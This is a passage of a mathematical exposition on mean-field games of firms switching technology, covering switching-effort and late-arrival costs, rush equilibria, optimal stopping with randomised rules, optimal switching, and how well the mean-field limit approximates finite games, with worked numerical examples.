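In the game solved above, each adopter raised the price of switching for the next one, and a firm chose its switching date. In Flandoli and colleagues' model of Italian companies, the crowd instead raises the cost of waiting, and a firm chooses how much effort to put into switching.

As before, a firm in D pays σ²λ² per unit of time to switch at rate λ, plus the adopter share p(t), until it switches or the closing date T arrives. One unit of cost is therefore what a firm would pay for a year in D with λ = 0 after all the others had switched, and σ is a length of time. If σ is one year, switching at a rate of 0.5 per year costs 0.25 a year, and switching at a rate of 1 per year costs 1. Doubling the rate quadruples the cost, so firms never all switch at the same instant, whereas in the previous game they could.

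### The best rate and the two equations

Writing v for the value in D, the general equation from the first section becomes

−dv/dt = min over λ of [ σ²λ² + p − λv ].

Raising λ slightly adds 2σ²λ to the cost of effort and v to the expected saving. The two are equal at the best rate given earlier:

λ = v/(2σ²).

At that rate the firm spends v²/(4σ²) on effort and expects to save v²/(2σ²), which is exactly twice as much. With σ = 1 and v = 0.4, it tries at a rate of 0.2, spends 0.04 a year and expects to save 0.08. Putting the best rate back into the equation gives

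dv/dt = −p + v²/(4σ²), with v(T) = 0.

All firms in D use the same rate, so the share follows

dp/dt = (1 − p)·v/(2σ²), with p(0) = p₀.

The first equation runs backward and the second forward, because v adds up costs still to come and p adds up switches that have already happened. A computer cannot step the two equations forward together, because v is known only at the end and p only at the start. Gomes and colleagues point out that the usual theory of differential equations does not guarantee that such a problem has a solution, or that it has only one.

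### Shooting

Flandoli and colleagues solve the pair of equations by the shooting method. They guess v(0), run both forward, and adjust the guess until v reaches zero exactly at T.

Suppose σ = 1, the starting share is 10% and the closing date is T = 2. If we guess v(0) = 0.3, v reaches zero too early, at t = 1.74. If we guess 0.6, it reaches zero too late, at t = 2.26. The right value is about 0.43. Firms then start switching at a rate of 0.21 a year, and 30% of them are in G by the closing date.

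This method starts from a guess of a single number, v(0), whereas the loop in the first section starts from a whole curve. Each equilibrium has its own v(0), so scanning every possible value finds them all. The scan can stop at σ√(2(1 + p₀)), which is 1.48 in this example, because v never returns to zero from a higher start.

Shooting works badly for long games. Once nearly everybody has switched, v settles near 2σ, where an error in v grows by a factor of e every σ years. With σ = 1 and T = 20, an error in the ninth decimal place of the guess can grow to about 0.5. For long games, it is safer to alternate between solving for v backward in time and p forward in time until they agree.

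### When few firms have switched

The equations have a simple solution while p is small. Then 1 − p is close to 1, and v² is much smaller than p, so

dv/dt = −p and dp/dt = v/(2σ²).

Differentiating the second equation and using the first gives

d²p/dt² = −ω²p, where ω = 1/(σ√2).

This is the equation of a swinging pendulum, and its solutions are waves. Firms make no effort at the closing date, so the share must be flat there, which puts the crest of the wave at T:

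p(t) = p₀·cos(ω(T − t))/cos(ωT).

By the closing date the initial share has grown by a factor of 1/cos(ωT), which is 1.85 when ωT = 1 and 5.9 when ωT = 1.4. With σ = 1, these values correspond to games of 1.41 and 1.98 years, so making the game 40% longer more than triples the final share. The effect is this large because a longer game gives firms more time to switch and more late-arrival costs to avoid by switching, so they also put more effort into it.

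As ωT approaches π/2 (about 1.57), the factor grows without limit, so the share is no longer small and the approximation breaks down. The full equations give the following final shares when σ = 1.

| Share in G at the start | T = 1.41 | T = 1.98 | T = 2.22 | T = 2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 5.1% | 13.6% | 51.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.58% | 4.4% | 50.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 50% |

In the first two columns, ten times as many early adopters lead to roughly ten times as many adopters at the end. At T = 2.22, where ωT = π/2, they lead to only about three times as many. At T = 2.74, the starting share hardly affects the final share, provided it isn't zero.

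### Why the curve bends downward

When Flandoli and colleagues solved the model numerically, the adopter share rose along a concave curve, steepest at the start and flattening towards the closing date. This holds for every choice of σ, T and p₀, because differentiating the forward equation gives

d²p/dt² = −(1 − p)/(2σ²) · [ p + v²/(4σ²) ],

which is never positive.

Two things slow switching. As the closing date approaches, a firm in D has less time left in which to pay, so it has less reason to hurry. The pool of firms still in D also shrinks. Firms may try harder early on, raising the switching rate v, but the number of firms left in D always falls at least twice as fast, in percentage terms, as v can grow. In the rush at T = 2.74 in the table, v climbs from 0.354 to 0.366 a year before falling to zero. Half of the firms that ever switch do so in the first 0.8 years.

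Imitation produces a different adoption curve. Flandoli and colleagues model households with dp/dt = a(1 − p)p, where p is the share that has adopted and a measures how strongly people copy one another. There are few adopters to copy at the start, so the share grows exponentially at first, and adoption slows only after half the population has adopted. They attribute the shape of the game's curve to firms acting early, and match it to a jump in Italian companies' installations in 2011.

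Planning at the outset, as the firms do, differs less than it seems from reacting at each moment, as imitators do. A firm that planned again halfway through would arrive at the same plan if the share was where it had expected. The closing date matters more, because every firm still in D would have to plan again if the government extended the subsidy by a year.

### The rush equilibrium

Suppose no firm has switched at the start. If firms expect nobody to switch, waiting costs nothing, so v is zero and nobody makes any effort. The expectation is then correct, so "nobody switches" is an equilibrium for all values of σ and T.

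If the game is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which no firm switches and another in which firms switch only because each expects the others to, as in a bank run. In the second, every firm is worse off than if none had switched, but no firm gains by holding back alone.

To find out when such a rush exists, we can plot the state of the game as a point on a plane, with p on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis. The point traces a path as time passes. For a rush, this path must start on the vertical axis, where p = 0, and end on the horizontal axis, where v = 0, after exactly time T.

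The equations allow only certain paths. Along any of them the quantity

p² + (1 − p)·v²/(2σ²)

stays constant, as one can check by differentiating it. At the closing date v is zero, so the constant equals P², where P is the final share. Solving for v and putting the result in the forward equation gives the speed at which the share rises:

dp/dt = ω·√((1 − p)(P² − p²)).

Without the factor 1 − p, the path would be a quarter of a circle once v is scaled suitably, and the point would take π/(2ω) to travel along it whatever the size of P. This is the property that lets a pendulum keep time whether it swings a little or somewhat more. The factor 1 − p slows the point down, and slows it more on larger paths. Substituting p = P·sin θ shows this directly:

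ωT = ∫ dθ/√(1 − P·sin θ), with θ running from 0 to π/2.

The integral is π/2 when P = 0, rises steadily with P and becomes infinite as P approaches 1. So no rush fits into a game of length π/(2ω) or less. Above that length, exactly one does. In terms of σ, the threshold is

T* = πσ/√2, or about 2.22σ.

With σ = 1, a game lasting 2.30 years allows a rush in which 10% of firms switch. The share rises to 50% at 2.74 years, 80% at 3.50 and 90% at 4.12. If the late-arrival cost were κp instead of p, the threshold would be πσ/√(2κ), so quadrupling the cost would halve the threshold.

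The threshold also appears in the loop from the first section. Suppose firms expect a small share of switchers that rises along a quarter of a sine wave until the closing date. Their best responses produce the same curve multiplied by (T/T*)². With σ = 1 and T = 1.5, an expected share of 1% leads to only 0.46% switching, the next round gives 0.21%, and the share shrinks towards zero. With T = 2.74, 1% leads to 1.5%, then 2.3%, and further rounds raise the share to the 50% of the rush. So when T is above T*, "nobody switches" is an equilibrium only if every firm is certain that nobody will switch.

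When there are a few early adopters, so that p₀ is above zero, the time a path takes again rises steadily with P, but now from zero to infinity. Every game length therefore matches exactly one final share, and the equilibrium is unique even though the late-arrival cost fails the monotonicity condition. The last column of the table shows that this equilibrium approaches the rush as p₀ shrinks towards zero in a game longer than T*.

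### Thresholds in other games

The argument about paths comes from *On non-unique solutions in mean field games* (Hajek and Livesay, 2019), which studies the follow-the-crowd game described earlier. In that game, players can move either way between two states and are penalized for being in the minority. The variables are the gap between the two groups and the difference in value between the two states. As long as both variables are positive and no player moves involuntarily, the equations are the late-arrival equations with σ² = ½. An empty G corresponds to an even split between the two states.

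Their threshold is therefore π/2, which is πσ/√2 for that σ. Just beyond it, a population that starts evenly split has three equilibria. It can stay split or gather in either state. The number rises to five at 3π/2 and seven at 5π/2, because longer games leave time for a majority to form in one state, break up and form again in the other. None of these extra equilibria can occur with late-arrival costs. A firm is never worse off in G than in D, so v never becomes negative and firms never switch back to D.

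Hajek and Livesay also show how involuntary movement delays the threshold. If players change state by accident at a rate η, it becomes

T* = (π − arccos 2η)/√(1 − 4η²).

At a rate of 0.25 it is 2.42 instead of 1.57, and it becomes infinite at ½, so the equilibrium is unique from that rate upwards. Bayraktar and Zhang count the equilibria of the same game by shooting backward from the closing date, where the difference in value is zero, and looking for every final slope that leads back to the right starting share.

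*On non-uniqueness and uniqueness of solutions in finite-horizon mean field games* (2017) studies a game in which a critical length arises in a different way. That game has one equilibrium below the critical length and up to three above it, with three whenever the population's average starting position is close enough to the centre. Exactly at the critical length, it can have infinitely many. In the late-arrival game, by contrast, "nobody switches" is still the only equilibrium from an empty start at T*.

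*Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games* (2025) gives a two-state game with just one step that has more than one equilibrium when the step is longer than a critical value. In one case, a population that starts evenly split can end up entirely in either state or stay evenly split. Anyone who simulates a switching game in discrete time should therefore check that a shorter time step gives the same number of equilibria.

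### Any number of states

Real adoption often has more than two stages. A firm might get a quotation, then apply for a permit, then build. Gomes and colleagues, in *Continuous time finite state mean field games*, set up the game for any number of states d. The adopter share becomes a list θ of the fractions of players in each state. A player in state i chooses a rate αⱼ of moving to each other state j and incurs a running cost c(i, θ, α), plus a closing cost ψᵢ(θ) that depends on its final state.

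If uᵢ is the lowest expected remaining cost in state i, then

−duᵢ/dt = min over α of [ c(i, θ, α) + Σⱼ αⱼ(uⱼ − uᵢ) ], with uᵢ(T) = ψᵢ(θ(T)).

The sum is the expected change in future cost from moving. Writing αᵢⱼ for the best rate from i to j, the population follows

dθᵢ/dt = Σⱼ θⱼαⱼᵢ − θᵢ·Σⱼ αᵢⱼ, with both sums over the other states j.

The population in each state changes at a rate equal to the inflow from other states minus the outflow. The cost at the final time may depend on the final distribution, so the equations for players' optimal costs and for the population distribution can be coupled at the final time as well as before it.

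The late-arrival model is the general model with two states, a cost of σ²λ² + p in D, a cost of σ²λ² in G and no closing costs. The general model lets firms go back from G to D, but here none would, because D is never cheaper. Shooting still works with more states, although the number of guesses grows. Only differences between values affect behaviour, so a game with ten states has nine unknown starting numbers to search for together.

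### What existence requires

Gomes and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the costs meet certain conditions. There must be a limit, the same for all switching rates, on how steeply the running and closing costs change with the distribution. The cost of effort must be smooth and curve upward by at least a fixed amount, so that each player has a single best rate that varies continuously. It must also eventually rise faster than in proportion to the rate, so that nobody wants to switch infinitely fast.

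Under these conditions the costs are bounded, so the value of being in any state is bounded, and so are the best switching rates. This limits how fast the population can change, and the limit is the same whatever path the players expect. The map from the path they expect to the path they produce is continuous, and it takes every path within the limit to another path within it. By a fixed-point theorem, there is then a path that the players produce when they expect it.

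The late-arrival model meets all the conditions, but the crowd-dependent switching cost strictly speaking does not, because the expected cost λ·k(p) gets steeper in p as the switching rate λ grows. No single bound on the slope therefore holds for all rates. Capping the switching rate solves this.

Cecchin and Fischer (2017), in *Probabilistic approach to finite state mean field games*, make weaker assumptions. Players choose from a closed and bounded set of actions, and switching rates and costs vary continuously. Under these assumptions, players may have to randomise among equally good actions, but ordinary strategies are enough if there is always a single best action.

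### What uniqueness requires

Smooth costs do not guarantee a unique equilibrium. In the rush example, the late-arrival costs are smooth, but the game still has two equilibria from an empty start. As shown earlier, the monotonicity condition can ensure uniqueness for games of any length. For games with d states, Gomes and colleagues require a strict form of this condition for the running costs, along with an effort cost that has enough curvature. Cecchin and Fischer also use the monotonicity condition in their setting.

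Both papers show that the equilibrium is also unique if the game's length T is small enough, however the crowd affects the costs. In a short game, changing what players expect has only a small effect on what they do, so any two expected paths lead to resulting paths that are closer together. The threshold for T depends on the game. With late-arrival costs and an empty start, it is exactly πσ/√2.

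Monotonicity also affects what happens in very long games. Gomes and colleagues define a stationary solution as a distribution that the players' best choices keep constant. They prove that there is only one such distribution under the monotonicity condition and a further condition that keeps differences in value bounded. The population is close to it halfway through a sufficiently long game, wherever it started. The late-arrival game instead has two stationary solutions, one with everybody in D and one with everybody in G. If the game is long enough, any positive starting share in G leads to a population with almost everybody in G, but a population that starts with nobody in G can stay in D indefinitely.

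## Choosing the moment to switch under uncertainty

In the late-arrival game, a firm chose how much effort to make, and the date of its switch was random. Here the firm chooses the date, but the value of switching is uncertain. Electricity prices change and factories win or lose orders, so panels that look like a poor purchase in March can look like a good one in June.

### The value of waiting

Under uncertainty, a fixed switching date is a bad plan because it ignores what the firm learns in the meantime. The firm needs a stopping time, which is a rule that determines at every moment whether to switch, based on what the firm has seen so far. One example is "install the first time electricity costs 30 cents". The rule "install on the day the price peaks" doesn't qualify, because nobody can recognise a peak until afterwards.

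Suppose a firm can install panels now or in a year. Today the panels are worth x thousand euros to the firm, and in a year they will be worth either 2 more or 2 less, with equal probability. Installation costs 5 now and will cost 5 + p in a year, where p is the share of firms that install now, because busy installers raise their prices. A firm without panels loses 0.5 over the year.

Installing now earns x − 5. A firm that waits will install only if the panels are then worth more than the price. For firms in the middle of the range, that happens only if the value goes up, so waiting is worth

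½(x + 2 − 5 − p) − 0.5.

Installing now and waiting are worth the same at x = 6 − p. The signals at which switching is best, here those with x of at least 6 − p, form the stopping region. If p is zero, a firm with x = 5.5 would earn 0.5 by installing now, but it waits because waiting is worth 0.75. Delaying gives the firm a chance to avoid a purchase that turns out badly.

The same comparison works in continuous time. Let the signal x drift at rate b and fluctuate with volatility s. Write g(t, x, p(t)) for the payoff from switching now, c for the running cost of waiting, and v(t, x) for the highest expected payoff. While the firm waits, v is expected to change at the rate

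𝓛v = ∂v/∂t + b·∂v/∂x + ½s²·∂²v/∂x².

The value function then satisfies

min[ c − 𝓛v, v − g ] = 0.

Neither term can be negative, and at least one must be zero. Where v is above g, the firm waits, and the expected rise in v exactly offsets the running cost. Where v equals g, the firm switches, because the expected gain from waiting would not exceed its cost. Mathematicians call g the obstacle because v can equal it but never fall below it.

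This condition is much harder to use in a game with N firms. *Mean-field games of optimal stopping* (Possamaï and Talbi, 2023) shows that a firm's value in such a game depends on the whole past of its rivals' signals, because that past determines which of them have already stopped. With a very large population and independent signals, the firm needs only the curve p(t), the probability that a typical firm has stopped by time t. The loop from the first section therefore still applies, with the obstacle problem as the firm's problem.

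In the two-date example, suppose that x is 7 for 20% of firms, 5.5 for 50% and 4 for the other 30%. If firms expect 20% to install now, the line is at 5.8 and only the first group installs, so the expectation is correct. If they expect 70%, the line is at 5.3 and the middle group also installs, so this expectation is also correct. In a third equilibrium, 50% install. The line is then at 5.5, the middle group is indifferent, and 60% of it installs.

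### When best responses are ordered

In this example, a higher expected share never makes a firm less willing to install now, so the actions are strategic complements. This is enough to find the lowest and highest equilibria. If firms expect nobody to install, 20% do, and if they expect 20%, the share stays at 20%. No equilibrium can be lower, because any equilibrium share is at least zero, so the response to it is at least the response to zero. If firms expect everyone to install, 70% do, and if they expect 70%, the share stays at 70%. By the same reasoning, no equilibrium can be higher.

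This argument carries over to whole stopping rules, as Carmona, Delarue and Lacker (2016) showed in *Mean Field Games of Timing and Models for Bank Runs*. They call one crowd earlier than another if, at every date, at least as many of its members have stopped. If an earlier crowd never raises the expected gain from waiting between one stopping time and a later one, then the best response to an earlier crowd is also earlier.

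Stopping times form a complete lattice, so any collection of them has a latest stopping time that comes before them all and an earliest one that comes after them all. Tarski's fixed-point theorem guarantees that an order-preserving map from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, so an equilibrium exists even if payoffs jump when the crowd changes slightly. If payoffs are also continuous in the crowd and the date, there is an earliest and a latest equilibrium, and in any other equilibrium each agent stops between the two. The proof does not require agents to see the true state of the world, and it allows for shocks that hit all of them.

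The condition is stricter than it looks, but a late-arrival cost satisfies it. The cost of waiting from one date to another is the area under the share curve between them, and that area is larger when the population switches earlier.

A switching price that depends on the crowd generally does not satisfy this condition. In the invented game, a firm pays 4 times the share that has already switched, and one firm might wait from t = 3.5 to t = 4.5. If all the others switch at t = 3, the price is 4 at both dates, so waiting does not raise it. If they all switch at t = 4, the price rises from 0 to 4 while the firm waits. Waiting is therefore cheaper when the others switch earlier, which violates the condition. Carmona and colleagues prove that if an agent's payoff depends only on the share that has stopped by the time it stops, the condition holds only when that share has no effect. The two-date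 example satisfies the condition because its price can rise only once, between the two dates.

Their motivating example, a bank run, has the same difficulty. The market value of the bank's assets fluctuates, and the assets would sell for less than that value in a fire sale. Depositors earn more than the market interest rate while they stay, and the bank fails once total withdrawals exceed the fire-sale value. A depositor who withdraws gets the full deposit if enough money is left, and otherwise gets whatever remains. As with the switching price, a run makes waiting worse only if it has not yet happened.

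When all depositors can see the market value of the bank's assets exactly, the only equilibrium is for everybody to withdraw at the moment the fire-sale value falls to the total of deposits. If deposits are 1 and a fire sale fetches 80% of market value, that happens when the assets are still worth 1.25, well before the bank is insolvent. All depositors get their money back in full, which Carmona and colleagues note is very unlike a typical bank run. There is no such simple solution for the version they consider realistic, in which each depositor sees only a noisy private signal of the bank's health.

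Possamaï and Talbi extend the ordered argument to games in which a player's state freezes when the player stops but still influences how the remaining players' states move. They also allow any suitable ordering of crowds, not only the one based on who stopped earlier.

### When identical agents have to randomise

The ordered argument does not help when there is crowding, and there may be no equilibrium in which identical agents all follow the same deterministic rule. For example, suppose a firm earns 1 − 2p if it installs panels, where p is the fraction of firms that install, and 0 if it does not. If all firms install, each loses 1 and would do better not to install. If none do, any one of them could earn 1 by installing.

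The only consistent share of firms installing is one half, where the firms are indifferent. Private signals can solve the problem if they give firms different reasons to act, because a threshold then separates those who install from those who don't. But a rule based on the signal treats all firms with the same signal alike, and an equilibrium may require that only some of them switch. Cosso, D'Andolfi and Dumitrescu (2026) report in *A new probabilistic approach for mean field games of optimal stopping* that Bertucci gave an example of a stopping game with fluctuating states that has no equilibrium in which every player follows a definite rule, and introduced "mixed solutions" to deal with it.

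The remedy is to let agents randomise. In the two-line example, every firm's best response is to install if the expected share is below one half and not to install if it is above. The share that installs therefore jumps from 1 to 0 and never equals the expected share. If firms may randomise, every share between 0 and 1 is a best response to an expected share of one half, including one half itself. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers maps like this, which return a set of best responses, but it requires each set to be convex. Randomising guarantees convexity because any mixture of two best responses is then also a best response.

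Cosso and colleagues describe a randomised stopping rule by a survival process L, the probability that the agent has not yet stopped, given what it has seen. L starts at 1 and can only fall. The agent draws a number U at random between 0 and 1 at the start and stops when L falls to U or below. If L drops to 0.6 in January and to 0 in December, 40% of agents stop in January and the rest in December. An ordinary stopping time is the special case in which L falls from 1 to 0 in one step.

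A randomised rule is optimal exactly when it meets two conditions. First, L, the probability that the agent has not yet stopped, may fall only when the value of continuing equals the payoff from stopping, which rules out stopping too early. Second, L must reach zero by the time further waiting would lower the agent's expected payoff, which rules out stopping too late. Within these limits, the agent can spread its stopping probability as it likes, so the population can produce the share of stopped agents that equilibrium requires. Cosso and colleagues, who prove this result, note that it is new even for a single-agent problem.

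Randomising does not make the agent better off, as Ferrari and Pajola (2025) briefly prove in *Existence of Strong Randomized Equilibria in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping*. A randomised rule's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from ordinary stopping times, one for each value of U, so it cannot exceed the best of them. As in the invented game, agents are indifferent, so their incentives do not explain why they randomise in the right proportions.

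Bouveret, Dumitrescu and Tankov proved in another way that an equilibrium exists, as Cosso and colleagues describe in their survey of the field. The typical agent chooses an occupation measure instead of a stopping rule. This measure records how likely the agent is to be still waiting in each state at each time. The constraints on these measures are linear, so the average of two allowed measures is also allowed, and linear programming can be used to look for the best one. Later work on electricity markets uses this method. The equilibria it gives correspond to Bertucci's mixed solutions. The method does not directly give the stopping rule that agents would follow, whereas L is part of the solution in the 2026 formulation.

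Possamaï and Talbi had already argued for randomised stopping times because they are easy to interpret as policies. They prove that equilibria in such rules exist for a large class of payoffs, including some under which an agent's preferred plan changes as time passes. They also derive a master equation for stopping games, which gives an agent's value as a function of time, its own state and the population's distribution. So far, their proof that a solution gives an equilibrium requires the solution to be smooth, which they do not expect in general.

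Whether an equilibrium is unique depends again on the direction of the crowd's effect. Cosso and colleagues prove uniqueness under a version of the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition. Under different assumptions, in which best responses are ordered, they use Tarski's theorem to obtain an earliest and a latest equilibrium, and they give iterative procedures that converge to each. With a further condition that leaves each agent only one best rule, the set of equilibria is a complete lattice. If the two iterative procedures reach the same equilibrium, it is the only one. Otherwise, all other equilibria lie between the two they reach.

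### Shocks that hit everyone

When a shock such as a surprise cut in the subsidy hits all firms at once, they have to respond to a path of the share that they cannot fully predict. An equilibrium then has to specify a path for every course the shock might take.

When best responses are ordered, this causes no new difficulty, and equilibria in ordinary stopping times exist for common shocks of any kind. Ferrari and Pajola also show that if one game's rewards are higher than another's in a suitable order, its earliest and latest equilibria are ordered in the same way. In the two-date example, suppose the loss from a year without panels rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The line moves down from 6 − p to 5.6 − p. An expected share of 20% now brings in the middle group, so the equilibrium with 20% of firms adopting early disappears, leaving only the one with 70%.

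Common shocks make it hard to prove that an equilibrium exists when there is crowding. The usual proof takes a sequence of near-equilibria and passes to the limit, but in the limit the crowd's behaviour may no longer be determined by the shock. Suppose the shock is a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the crowd moves early if its n-th decimal digit is even. For every n, the number determines what the crowd does. As n grows, however, knowing the number to any fixed accuracy gives less and less information about that digit, and in the limit the crowd's behaviour looks like a separate coin toss. Carmona and colleagues therefore prove the existence of "weak" equilibria, in which the crowd's path can be random even after the common shock is known. They could prove it only for agents who observe everything, after finding a flaw in an earlier proof that covered partial information.

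Ferrari and Pajola keep the crowd's path tied to the shock and put all the extra randomness in the agents' stopping rules. They start from approximate equilibria, which earlier work had shown to exist, and let the approximation error shrink to zero. A sequence of ordinary stopping times may have no stopping time as its limit, for the same reason as in the digit example. It does have a limit among randomised stopping times, and that limit is an exact equilibrium.

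The theorem applies only when the common shock has a list of separate possible outcomes, finite or infinite, such as the subsidy levels a government might announce. The crowd's behaviour is then a list of ordinary distributions of stopping times, one for each outcome. The theorem does not cover a common shock that varies continuously, such as a national electricity price modelled as Brownian motion. Ferrari and Pajola also assume that the crowd affects rewards only through a quantity that moves continuously over time, which excludes a cost that jumps as soon as a group of agents stops.

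### Switching more than once

Many switches are steps in a longer sequence, and some can be reversed. The obstacle condition extends to these cases, but the obstacle in each state becomes the value of the best other state minus the cost of switching to it, instead of a given payoff. The values of all the states must be found together because each state's obstacle depends on the values of the others.

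*A Time-Dependent Switching Mean-Field Game on Networks Motivated by Optimal Visiting Problems* (Bagagiolo and Marzufero, 2022) models a crowd, such as tourists in a historic city, in which everyone has several places to visit. An agent's state is the list of places it has already seen, so three places give eight states and six routes. At each state, the agent chooses where to go next and when to switch, and it cannot change that choice until it gets there. The cost of a switch depends on how many agents are in each state. It also rises without limit as the agent allows less time for the switch, for instance in inverse proportion to that time. Agents incur a penalty for finishing before the closing date or for not finishing at all.

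One of the simplest examples shows how identical agents have to divide. Each agent must pass through one of three places, where the costs are 1, 2 and 3 times the fraction of agents who choose that place. The only equilibrium sends 6/11 of the agents to the first, 3/11 to the second and 2/11 to the third, so the cost is 6/11 at each place. If agents used only the first two places, each would face a cost of 2/3, while the third place would be empty and have zero cost.

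In the full model, agents also choose when to switch, which makes it difficult to prove that an equilibrium exists. Because a rushed switch has such a high cost, there is a minimum gap between an agent's switches, and the number of agents in a state changes in jumps. The average of two paths with five jumps each can have ten jumps, so the natural set of paths to search is not convex. Bagagiolo and Marzufero therefore divide time into steps of length ε and round the best switching dates to this grid. Since jumps can then occur only on fixed dates, they can apply Kakutani's theorem to prove that an approximate equilibrium exists. Here ε measures how far the dates have been rounded and, unlike the epsilon in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, does not directly limit what an agent could gain by deviating.

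Letting ε go to zero gives an exact equilibrium if each switch always has a single best date, and they describe costs that ensure this. If an interval of dates is equally good, agents who decided at the same moment can spread out over it in ever more complicated ways as the grid gets finer. They leave that case open, along with a general condition for uniqueness, which depends on the shape of the network.

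Liang, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Mean Field Competition of Optimal Switching*, study agents who can switch back and forth between a finite number of effort levels as they race to finish a project, such as research toward a patent. An agent at effort u finishes at a rate of u per unit of time. Higher effort can cost more, every change of level has its own cost, and the prize for finishing falls with the share of agents who have already finished. An equilibrium in definite rules may not exist here either. If the levels are 1 and 2, for example, an equilibrium may exist only when average effort is 1.4, which requires 40% of the agents still working to be at the higher level.

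Their solution is to add a small term to each agent's payoff that rewards unpredictable switching. This is called entropy regularisation, because entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If V_k is the value of working at level k, and g_kj the cost of changing from k to j, the best rate of switching becomes

exp[ (V_j − V_k − g_kj)/η ],

where η sets the weight on entropy. Suppose the gain from changing level falls short of the cost by 0.5. With η = 0.5, the agent still switches at a rate of 0.37. With η = 0.1 the rate is 0.007, and with η = 0.05 it is 0.00005. As η shrinks, agents almost never make switches that lose them anything.

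For any positive η, the best response is a smooth function of the values, and the game has the form of the finite-state games in the previous section. Liang and colleagues prove that this game always has an equilibrium. They also show that, at least along some sequence of values of η going to zero, the equilibria approach a randomised equilibrium of the original race.

Whether the equilibrium is unique depends on the shape of the prize. In this race, the Lasry–Lions condition requires the prize to be a convex function of the share p that has finished, so that it falls steeply at first and then levels off. A prize of (1 − p)², for example, satisfies the condition and gives the first to finish 1, the median finisher 0.25 and the last nothing. A prize that falls linearly only just satisfies it. For two different equilibrium paths, the test gives minus half the squared gap between them at the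 end, as it did for the linear switching price, and that gap is zero because everyone eventually finishes. The equilibrium is still unique because the entropy term gives each agent exactly one best response.

With a convex prize, agents can also find the equilibrium by fictitious play, in which they repeatedly respond to the average of all the paths seen so far. Liang and colleagues prove that, after n rounds, an agent can gain at most a constant times log(n)/n by deviating. In the original race without entropy, a strictly convex prize makes the path of the finishing share unique, although different mixtures of effort may produce it. These results assume that the lowest effort level is above zero, so nobody can drop out of the race.

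## Why the limit approximates a large finite game

Real populations are finite, so a mean-field equilibrium is useful only if it at least roughly describes a game with N players. It can do so in two ways. The first, which theorists call approximation, means that if all N players use the mean-field equilibrium strategy, none of them can gain much by doing something else. This makes the strategy reasonable advice. The second, convergence, means that the players' behaviour in an exact equilibrium of the N-player game approaches the mean-field equilibrium as N grows. Anyone who wants to predict what a few hundred well-informed firms will do needs convergence, which is harder to prove.

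### Playing the limit strategy among N firms

Suppose each of N firms uses the rate λ(t) from the mean-field equilibrium, whatever the others do. Cecchin and Fischer prove that a single firm can gain at most C/√N by deviating, even if its new strategy reacts to every installation it sees. The constant C does not depend on N. The limit strategies are therefore an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, and epsilon shrinks as N grows.

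The proof is easiest to follow when a firm's switching rate depends only on its own effort. The firms that keep to λ(t) then switch independently, and each is in G at time t with probability p(t). The share of them in G has mean p(t) and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N), which is at most 1/(2√N). The deviating firm can move the share by at most 1/N, because the others do not react to it.

Now suppose that a change of δ in the share changes a firm's running cost by at most Kδ. Over a game of length T, the firm's expected cost then differs from what it would pay if the share followed p(t) exactly by at most

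e = KT·(1/(2√N) + 1/N).

This holds for the limit strategy and for every deviation. The limit strategy therefore costs at most e more in the finite game than against the curve p(t). No strategy costs less against the curve than the limit strategy, which is a best response to it, and watching rivals does not help when the curve is already known. A deviation costs at most e less in the finite game than against the curve, so the deviating firm gains at most 2e.

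In the late-arrival game, K is 1. With σ = 1, a starting share of 10% and T = 2, a firm's expected total cost is about 0.43. The bound 2e is 0.24 for 100 firms, more than half of that cost. It falls to 0.02 for 10,000 firms.

The crowd may also affect switching rates directly, as when a busy installer makes every customer wait longer. Firms are then no longer independent, so Cecchin and Fischer use a coupling argument that pairs each firm with an imaginary twin. The twin draws the same random numbers, but its rate depends on the curve p(t) instead of the actual share. The twins are independent, so their share stays within about 1/√N of the curve. A firm and its twin can diverge only to the extent that the actual share differs from the curve, so the gap grows at a rate at most proportional to its size, and therefore at most exponentially.

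A deviating firm now changes its rivals' rates, which changes the share further. This argument's bound on the firm's total effect contains the factor exp(2KT), where K measures how strongly the crowd affects the rates. The factor is about 7 when KT = 1 and about 22,000 when KT = 5, so for long games with strong feedback, the guarantee may mean little unless the population is enormous.

Some mean-field equilibria require players to randomise between actions, but Cecchin and Fischer show that strategies without randomisation are enough in the finite game. If a player would choose high effort with probability 40% in equilibrium, they can instead alternate quickly between high and low effort, spending 40% of each short interval on high effort. Alternating faster brings the result as close as required to that of the randomised strategy.

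### How much a firm can really gain

The bound comes from comparing costs, and the gain from deviating is often much smaller than the error in the costs. In the one-year example from the first section, a firm picks its probability λ of installing, at an effort cost of λ²/2. Suppose now that a firm without panels loses 0.5, plus 0.8 times any excess of the adopter share over one half. In the limit, every firm chooses λ = 0.5, and half install.

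With 100 rivals, the number who install varies around 50. The loss rises when more than 50 install but doesn't fall when fewer do, so the expected loss is 0.516 instead of 0.5. The best deviation is to choose λ = 0.516, which gains only 0.00013. With 10,000 rivals, the expected loss is 0.5016 and the gain is 0.0000013. This hundredfold increase in population reduces the error in the loss by a factor of 10, as 1/√N does, and the gain by a factor of 100, as 1/N does. The gain falls faster because a small mistake near the best choice leaves a player only slightly worse off.

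This helps only if each firm has a single best choice. Suppose instead that a firm can install for a flat cost of 0.5, with no effort to adjust. The limit game still has an equilibrium in which half the firms install, and each firm is indifferent between installing and not. But with 100 rivals, a firm that installs for certain instead of tossing a coin saves 0.008, and with 10,000 it saves 0.0008. The gain falls like 1/√N here, so no better general rate is possible without further assumptions. Cecchin and Fischer report that Basna and colleagues obtained a rate of 1/N in a related model, under assumptions similar to those that give each player a single best action.

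The assumption that costs vary smoothly with the share also matters. If costs are continuous but can be arbitrarily steep, the gain still tends to zero, but the theorem no longer gives a rate. If costs jump, the approximation can fail. Suppose a firm without panels loses 0.5 when at most half the others have installed and 1 when more than half have. In the limit, λ = 0.5 is an equilibrium. In a finite population that aims at one half, the share ends up above one half nearly half the time, so a firm without panels has an expected loss of about 0.75. A firm that switched to λ = 0.75 would gain about 0.03, however large N is.

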